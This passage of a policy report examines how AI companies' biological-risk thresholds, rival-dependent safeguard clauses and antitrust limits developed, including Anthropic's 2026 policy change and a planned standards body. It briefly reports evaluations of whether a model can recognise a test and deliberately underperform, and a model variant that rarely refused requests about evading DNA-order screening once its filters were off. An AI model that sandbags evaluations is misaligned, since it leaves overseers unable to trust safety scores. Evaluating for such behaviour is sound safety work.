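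Anthropic is in much the same position. It kept the stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8, but it is harder to determine whether its newest models have reached the threshold for expert teams.

Google has taken a different approach, with a second biological threshold below the critical level. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, calls this lower threshold a tracked capability level. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this was the first version to appear without a press release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses that model against both levels for CBRN. The extra level lets Google recognise that a model gives some dangerous help without declaring that it has reached the critical level.

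The Gemini 4 Argon report also examines whether the model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly in it. This matters for any policy that depends on what a company can rule out, because a low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could.

Outside testers now find less to report about new models' knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct improvement in biology. Its most important finding was that an early variant, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout. Once a developer treats a model as past the threshold, testing its safeguards this way is more useful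 than measuring its knowledge again.

Some of OpenAI's newer tests concern work that only trained scientists do. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that asks the model to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. Another asks it to invent new methods in computational biology, and a third, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone. These tests are closer to OpenAI's critical level than to its threshold for novices. But OpenAI calls the first two exploratory, so neither seems to have a score at which the company would have to act.

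## Staff moves and shared advisers

None of the best-known staff moves between AI companies shows that someone brought a biological threshold from one company to another. The role of shared advisers is better documented. METR originated the general design of safety frameworks, and both Anthropic and G42 credit it with helping them. But neither credits METR with the focus on novices, which biosecurity researchers had already written about.

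### What a staff move has to show

For a staff move to count as evidence of influence, the person should have worked on safety frameworks or biological risk at both organisations, and the second organisation's framework or testing should then have changed to resemble the first's.

Both conditions matter because coincidences are common. Anthropic has revised its policy about every four months, so almost anyone who joined the company would have seen a new version soon afterwards, whatever their job.

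Even a move that met both conditions would not be conclusive, since a company can copy a rival's published threshold without hiring anyone. The strongest evidence would be an unpublished detail, such as the pass mark for a test, appearing at the second company after the person arrived. Outsiders could rarely see that, so the lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that staff moves had no effect.

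### Moves between companies

The move of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI does not explain the shared novice threshold. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Dario Amodei was head of safety at OpenAI before launching Anthropic in 2021, and Daniela Amodei led safety and policy at OpenAI for part of 2020. OpenAI did not publish a framework until December 2023, so they could not have brought a published threshold with them. If the threshold had come from earlier work at OpenAI, it should have appeared in Anthropic's first policy, which instead described a general increase in the risk of misuse.

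Jan Leike's 2024 move from OpenAI to Anthropic fits the dates better. Leike had co-led an OpenAI safety team focused on long-term risks, and Bloomberg News' *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024) reported the move on 28 May. About five months later, Anthropic added a reference to people with basic technical backgrounds to its policy, which brought it closer to OpenAI's grade for people with basic training.

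However, the plans Quartz quoted for Leike's new team did not concern biology or safety frameworks. They included scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard to check) and automated alignment research, which he described as continuing the mission of his OpenAI team. The case therefore fails the first condition, and the change in Anthropic's policy was probably a coincidence.

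OpenAI's appointment of Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness is a closer match, because OpenAI's framework governs preparedness work. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported the vacancy in December 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* confirms the appointment with statements from Scandinaro and Sam Altman. According to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026), Scandinaro joined Anthropic's technical staff in May 2025 and announced his OpenAI appointment on 3 February 2026.

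The Decoder describes his work at Anthropic only as AI safety, so it is unclear whether he dealt with its framework or with biology. He can't have brought the novice threshold to OpenAI, because OpenAI's first framework already had one and the company adopted the present wording in April 2025, before he joined Anthropic. His arrival did not lead to a quick change either. In late May, OpenAI (2026) wrote in a separate document on its legal obligations that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

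OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite that framework, and the new version will be a better test. If it describes a well-resourced team that lacks a rare specialist, as Anthropic's threshold for experts does, Scandinaro's move would be one possible explanation. It would be hard to separate from others, though, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite to the growing abilities of OpenAI's models.

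Someone else may also be in charge of the biological part. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

Paul Christiano comes closest to meeting the first condition. He founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and did much of the design work on the first safety frameworks. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 and serves on the committee that oversees its risk management (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). But OpenAI was still using its existing biological levels in November, and his statement is about losing control of AI systems and doesn't mention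 biological weapons. He wants developers to work towards shared safety standards, so he could still influence the threshold.

Moves involving government institutes and testing contractors are harder to judge, because these organisations usually have no threshold of their own to compare. Someone who had tested several companies' models at an institute could join a company knowing how its rivals ran their tests, though confidentiality rules would limit what they could share. Any influence would appear mainly in the company's testing, which outsiders see only in part.

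The Forum published a sentence about novices that closely follows Anthropic's, but it could have taken the wording from Anthropic's public text without hiring anyone.

### METR's part in the first frameworks

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the idea of a safety framework on 26 September 2023, when the organisation still used the name ARC Evals. It recommended that each framework cover five things:

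- the dangerous capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue
- the protections a company needs
- tests that give early warning
- what the company will do if its protections fall behind, including pausing
- how others can check that the company keeps its promises

METR credited Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

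In its first policy, published a week earlier, Anthropic wrote that its commitments were in the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) singled out ARC Evals' help with tests of whether models can act autonomously. For biology, Anthropic planned to work out the threats with "world-class biosecurity experts", whom it did not name. ARC Evals' advice therefore helps explain why Anthropic wrote a framework with thresholds and matching safeguards, but not how it came to define the biological threshold.

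However, METR's post contained the idea behind novice uplift. Its first example of a dangerous capability was biological. METR argued that someone with enough expertise could probably already build a dangerous weapon, and that future models might make such expertise widely available. It cited two 2023 papers, one by Sandbrink and one by SecureBio co-founder Kevin Esvelt and colleagues.

Less than three months later, OpenAI published its grades for people with basic training and people with none. The resemblance is too general to show whether OpenAI took the concern from METR, from the same papers or from biosecurity specialists it consulted.

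### Comparisons and templates

METR's later publications made it easier for companies to write similar frameworks. In August 2024 it published the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, with excerpts from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies that had promised at Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025 could study all three in one document. METR's web page on company policies also referred readers to the Forum's brief on the components of a framework.

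METR also wrote templates. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is for developers whose models are not among the most capable, and it begins with cheap, preliminary tests. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, last updated in August 2025, is more detailed and includes a ready-made threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it gives "expert-level, interactive guidance" that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed in developing, acquiring or deploying a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. Amazon's framework uses almost the same phrase about expert-level help.

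The template defines this threshold partly by other companies' decisions. METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took precautions because their models might have reached equivalent thresholds. METR then presumes that any model with similar scores on biological tests has also reached the threshold, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, indicates otherwise. A company that adopted this text would follow the three companies' judgments about their own models, as well as their general idea of the threshold, without talking to any of them.

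Google later changed its verdict on Deep Think, so a company using the template after that would have had to choose between the two verdicts. The laboratory trial of novices was too imprecise to show which was right.

The August template came too late to influence the thresholds in the Forum's May 2025 brief. It could have influenced later texts, but this would be hard to trace because METR put the template in the public domain, where companies can copy it without giving credit. METR's *Published company policies* describes the templates as illustrative, not as recommendations, and offers help to companies considering a framework.

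### Which companies credit the same advisers

G42 says it developed its framework in collaboration with METR and SaferAI. In its press release, G42 says their insights "helped shape" its governance and its strategies for reducing risk. It does not credit them with the biological threshold.

Magic, the only other Seoul signatory outside the Forum with a novice threshold, seems to have read METR's work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that Magic listed "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation (ARA)" among its threats. METR had used the same term and abbreviation in 2023 for models that can acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges.

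The two non-members whose thresholds most resemble those of Forum members both have some connection to METR, so they could plausibly have learned of the idea through METR without joining the Forum. Magic could also have picked up the term elsewhere, since it had been public for most of a year.

METR's work also overlapped with the Frontier Model Forum's. Chris Painter, whom METR had thanked in 2023, was on the panel at the Forum's February 2025 event about harmonising frameworks.

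Biosecurity advisers are harder to trace through the frameworks because companies seldom name them there. The main exception is SecureBio, which xAI named in its framework. Anthropic and OpenAI also credited SecureBio in their 2025 model reports.

But companies that shared an adviser did not always adopt the same threshold. xAI and Google both used SecureBio's tests, yet neither defined the danger in terms of novices. SecureBio's advice may have affected how companies test models more than how they word their thresholds.

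### How a threshold can spread without an agreement

Suppose a specialist who ran biological tests at one company takes a similar job at another. They have to leave confidential documents behind, but they still know how to design a trial with science graduates, which contractors do good work, and what a useful description of an attacker contains. When the new employer needs a draft threshold, the specialist will probably start with the kind they already know. The two companies could end up with similar wording and tests even though nobody proposed a common standard.

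Professional norms can also make companies' policies similar without anyone changing jobs. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous biological materials. People trained in laboratory safety already think in these terms, so a graded scheme they designed at another company might resemble Anthropic's even if they didn't copy it.

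In 2023 METR predicted that anyone writing wider rules would benefit from the practices companies had tested under their frameworks, and would have "people to hire" who had carried them out. It was thinking mainly of regulation, but rival companies can hire the same people.

### Whether a small field would have agreed anyway

The opposing explanation is that people who work on AI and biosecurity belong to a small field, read the same papers, and would have chosen a novice threshold wherever they worked. If so, staff moves and shared advisers reflect a common background and had little effect of their own.

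The dates support this explanation, because Sandbrink's paper and METR's post both appeared before any company had published a threshold for novices, and both described the danger of making expertise widely available. The differences among the companies' texts, such as their baseline years and examples of basic training, also support it. If an employee had carried a draft from one company to another, more of these details should match, as they do in Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks.

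If the Frontier Model Forum was right that biosafety specialists outside the companies share the novice threshold, a company could have learned of it from almost any specialist it consulted. That would weaken the case that the Forum itself influenced the companies.

But a common background does not explain why xAI and Google, which also had contact with this field, describe the danger differently. A biological threshold was also not obvious to every company that builds language models, since Cohere left biological weapons out of its framework. Companies may have needed some contact with biosecurity specialists before they would adopt the threshold, although Cohere may simply have thought its own models too weak to be dangerous in biology.

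## Safeguards that depend on rivals, and the limits set by antitrust law

In June 2025, every member of the Forum tied its safeguards in some way to what other companies did. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept the option of relaxing their protections if rivals had weaker ones. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon measured a model's risk against tools already available. Such clauses give companies a commercial reason to want common thresholds, since a company loses fewer customers by guarding its models if its rivals guard theirs. Antitrust law limits how companies can coordinate on those thresholds. Rivals can usually share safety information and describe good practice, but an agreement to hold back their products could be illegal.

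### What each framework allows

The table summarises the clauses as the Frontier Model Forum described them in its June 2025 technical report.

| Company | What has to happen elsewhere | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer releases a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own requirements | Confirm the change, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
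| Anthropic | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Reconsider its required safeguards | Stay more conservative than that developer and press for regulation |
| Google | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Decide not to adopt its own | None listed |
| Google, for security | Similar models are widely available and have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks | Adjust the level of security | None listed |
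| Microsoft | Other tools, including downloadable models, offer the same help | Count only the help its model adds | None listed |
| Meta | Other tools, including rivals' leading models, already make the outcome possible | Treat the outcome as not "net new" | None listed |
| Amazon | Public research or existing tools offer the same help | Count only "material" uplift beyond them | None listed |

OpenAI has to decide to use its clause and announce that it has done so, whereas the baselines of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon change without any such decision. A careless developer could make all three companies' thresholds harder to cross by releasing a capable model for anyone to download, and none of the three would have to change the wording of its policy or tell the public.

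OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the company's four conditions, and the one about overall risk matters most. Another, that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival, is easy to meet if the rival is careless. If the rival's filters stopped 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could let its own fall from 95% to 60% and still meet it. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but it is weakest after a rival has released a badly guarded model, which is when it is most needed, because a second such model adds less risk than the first. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when OpenAI published it.

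Anthropic's clause could apply sooner than OpenAI's, because a rival only had to be on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI added its clause after Google and Anthropic had theirs, and like Anthropic it promised to remain stricter than the rival. OpenAI may have borrowed the idea, though companies facing the same competition could easily have come up with it separately.

OpenAI's clause still seems to be in force. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, but its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, applies the existing one. Google and Meta have revised their frameworks since the Forum's report. Anthropic has changed its approach to rivals the most.

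### Anthropic's change in February 2026

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In version 2.2, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause even if rivals continue. This version separates the company's own plans, which don't depend on what other companies do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

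Anthropic gave several reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its own uncertainty made it harder to convince others. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. The laboratory trial of novices had not settled the matter, and newer models were out by the time such studies finished.

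Anthropic also pointed to a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation, and to protections that no company could provide alone. It cited RAND's highest standard for securing a model's weights, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considered that standard impossible to meet at the time.

These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not yet happened, so the change was a response to competition it expected, although one executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing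 development*).

People disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. A personal defence of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer trusted any AI company's safety promises. The defence is right about the text, but rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can rewrite when keeping it would hurt the company. A common threshold needs rivals to be able to rely on each other's promises.

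The change removed less for the novice threshold than headlines suggested. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing biological protections whatever its rivals do. In that respect, the plan is firmer than the old clause, which would have let Anthropic reconsider those protections if a rival passed the threshold without protections of its own.

The gap is larger at Anthropic's threshold for expert teams. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt safeguards there that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, probably including security close to RAND's second-highest level. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat. It could therefore release a model past this threshold with weaker protections than it thinks the industry needs.

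An appendix to the policy sets out how rivals' behaviour would affect Anthropic:

- If Anthropic had a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it would delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.
- If every competitor with such a model could make that argument, Anthropic would match or exceed their protections, and delay until it could.
- If one competitor had a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it would make a significant effort to match it, but would not necessarily delay.

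Anthropic defines "highly capable" by how far a model can automate or speed up research, so a model could cross both biological thresholds without triggering either of the two promises to delay. The promise about better safeguards does cover biology. If Google found a cheap filter that caught many more dangerous requests, Anthropic would try to match it, which would bring the two companies' protections closer together without any agreement.

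In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay in the case that worried it most, in which competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover.

### How small increases add up

Suppose five models come out one after another, from one company or several, and each raises the risk of a biological attack by 20% over the last. Every developer has promised to add safeguards if its model raises the risk by 50%. The table compares the results of measuring that rise from the previous model (a moving baseline) and from the starting point (a fixed baseline).

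| Release | Total risk, if the start is 1 | Moving baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.20 | 20% rise, no action | 20% rise, no action |
| Second | 1.44 | 20% rise, no action | 44% rise, no action |
| Third | 1.73 | 20% rise, no action | 73% rise, add safeguards |
| Fourth | 2.07 | 20% rise, no action | 107% rise, add safeguards |
| Fifth | 2.49 | 20% rise, no action | 149% rise, add safeguards |

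With a moving baseline, no developer acts, and each can truthfully report that its own model made little difference. Yet five successive 20% increases leave the risk about two and a half times as high as it started (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). The Forum calls this "risk creep".

A moving baseline limits how much risk one release can add, but not the total. It also gives companies a reason to release improvements in small steps. A single model that raised the risk by 60% would need safeguards, but two successive models that each raised it by about 27% would not, even though the total increase is about the same. This can happen without planning, because developers that release a model every few weeks will tend to take small steps.

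The example assumes that someone can measure a 20% rise, which nobody can do at present. Even the laboratory trial of novices was far too imprecise for that. This is another argument against a moving baseline, which requires assessors to detect small differences between one model and the next. Differences from a fixed starting point are larger and easier to detect. OpenAI used this kind of reasoning when it treated ChatGPT agent as High after a series of small improvements.

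### What a fixed baseline costs

A company that keeps a fixed baseline of safeguards can be at a disadvantage if its rivals don't. It has to pay for filters and monitoring, and its filters will sometimes block students and researchers with legitimate questions. If a rival has an equally capable model, some of those customers will switch to it. An attacker can switch too, so the public may gain little from the company's safeguards.

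Both companies might prefer that both keep the fixed baseline, because the risk would be lower and neither would lose customers to the other. But each would do better commercially by dropping it, whatever the other did. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers may not be able to sustain a fixed baseline without industry-wide or international standards. It adds that a fixed baseline does not account for changes in the threat unrelated to AI.

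This pressure depends on how burdensome the safeguards are. Anthropic found that its biological protections were feasible at reasonable cost, and Google kept similar ones on Gemini 3 Pro even after deciding that the model was below its threshold. Competition therefore doesn't seem to have made safeguards against novice uplift impractical. Protections against more dangerous abilities may be more burdensome. As Astra neared OpenAI's critical cyber threshold, the company introduced monitoring with a computing overhead that Constantin put at about 20%.

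Clauses that refer to rivals can also help companies cooperate. If each company keeps its safeguards on condition that the others do, none gains much by dropping them first. But this works only if the companies can see one another's safeguards, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its own conditions have been met. The members' information-sharing agreement could supply some of that information.

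The Forum suggested that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry standard, and share enough about their safeguards for others to check. This would stop a single company from falling behind, but not the whole industry from becoming less strict, since the standard would fall with it.

### What competition law lets rivals agree on

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or cut output, as illegal almost automatically. They judge most others, usually including voluntary technical standards, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The ban applies to agreements, so a company can generally decide on its own to delay a product or copy a rival's published policy.

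An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would face a similar objection.

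The table applies these principles to steps AI companies might take on biological risk. It is only a rough guide, because courts have little experience with such agreements.

| What the companies do | Thresholds or pace | Likely antitrust risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about dangerous abilities or jailbreaks | Thresholds | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Describe a common threshold that each company applies for itself | Thresholds | Low |
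| Recommend a number for "significant" uplift | Thresholds | Fairly low, if companies are free to ignore it |
| Agree that none of them will release a model past the threshold without certain safeguards | Both | Higher, because the agreement limits products |
| Agree to train or release models more slowly | Pace | High |

The Forum has stayed near the top of this table. Its May 2025 brief described a threshold, left each company to decide what "significant" meant, and set no shared rule for releasing models. Lawyers might well have advised this caution, but the Forum also lacked the evidence to agree on a number, so it doesn't show that antitrust law held the Forum back.

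The Seoul pledge comes closer to what antitrust law forbids, because in paragraph IV the companies promised not to deploy a model if they could not bring its risk below a threshold. However, each company sets its own threshold and judges its own model, so the pledge isn't a joint decision about any product.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development and strengthening safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed an antitrust suit against the four companies in federal court in California. They seek to represent paying subscribers across the country, according to the Associated Press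 article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

The subscribers argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, making subscriptions less valuable. They date most of the coordination to 12 September but say it began in July, when senior staff at several AI companies signed a statement calling on governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against any company slowing down alone.

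The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves, but not to a company slowing down on its own for safety or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving AI safety to private agreements between powerful companies would itself be dangerous.

The lawsuit concerns pace, and the claims that Huamani describes do not involve biological thresholds. Three of the four defendants belong to the Forum, but describing a threshold that each company applies alone is very different from agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs' argument could still apply if the Forum's members agreed not to release any model past the threshold until an outside body approved the safeguards. Subscribers could then complain again that rivals had jointly held back a product.

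The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement. Four executives publicly supporting an idea on the same day is some evidence of coordination, but it doesn't establish that they promised one another anything.

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem, writing that the government would not need to take part in the companies' discussions but would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but didn't think companies had to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. Both could be right, since companies may need a waiver to agree on pace but not to compare tests. The four companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment on the lawsuit.

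OpenAI has since argued for more collective action by the leading companies. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that they pace development together, while governments take measures to change incentives and make monitoring easier. OpenAI promises detailed proposals later.

An antitrust exemption faces strong opposition. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation. But guidance from regulators might be enough to let companies work together on biological thresholds without an exemption. For example, regulators could confirm that companies may agree on how to run an uplift trial or recommend what size of effect should count as significant, as long as each company makes its own decisions about release.

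### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could go further than the Forum. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they had discussed it before Amodei's essay. The latest detailed reports date from late September 2026, and the body does not seem to have launched by early December.

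Stan reports that the plan is modeled on FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms in the United States. The comparison is only partly apt, because FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the law requires most brokers to join. The AI companies' body would have no government oversight, and nobody has explained how it would enforce its standards.

According to the fullest account of its plans, the proposed body would support outside testing before models are released, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and specify how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, which could duplicate the work of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Candidates for scientific adviser included Paul Christiano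 and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, so people who helped to design the first safety frameworks might also help to standardise them. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list.

Some other large developers oppose the idea. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised Trump against it. Meta is a member of the Forum, so the Forum's members agree less about a body with real authority than they did about describing a threshold. According to 李, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia also publicly opposed an earlier plan for a joint public and private regulator.

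Other critics fear that the largest companies would write standards that smaller rivals could not meet, especially developers who let anyone download their models. Antitrust law also covers this danger. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting to keep a plastic alternative out of a fire safety code, and the Supreme Court held that they were not immune from an antitrust claim. A rule requiring biological safeguards to work even after someone has copied a model might be sensible, but it would hurt the three founders' competitors more than the founders.

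Bill Gates has argued that self-regulation is not enough for AI. One person involved in the Forum's work doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies mainly to respond to public concern.

李 reports that the new body would develop standards and benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. These would set a threshold for testing a model, but would not define how much help to a novice is too much. Meta and many developers of downloadable models would probably be outside the first round, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

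None of the published plans mentions a biological threshold, but a body that specifies how companies should keep their existing promises would eventually have to address one. Anthropic has promised certain protections for models that "significantly help" people with basic training, and an auditor cannot check that promise without deciding what "significantly" means. If the body gave its auditors one definition, the three companies, which already describe the threshold in similar words, would also have a common way of applying it. The auditors could only check whether each company had followed its own rules if each kept its own definition.
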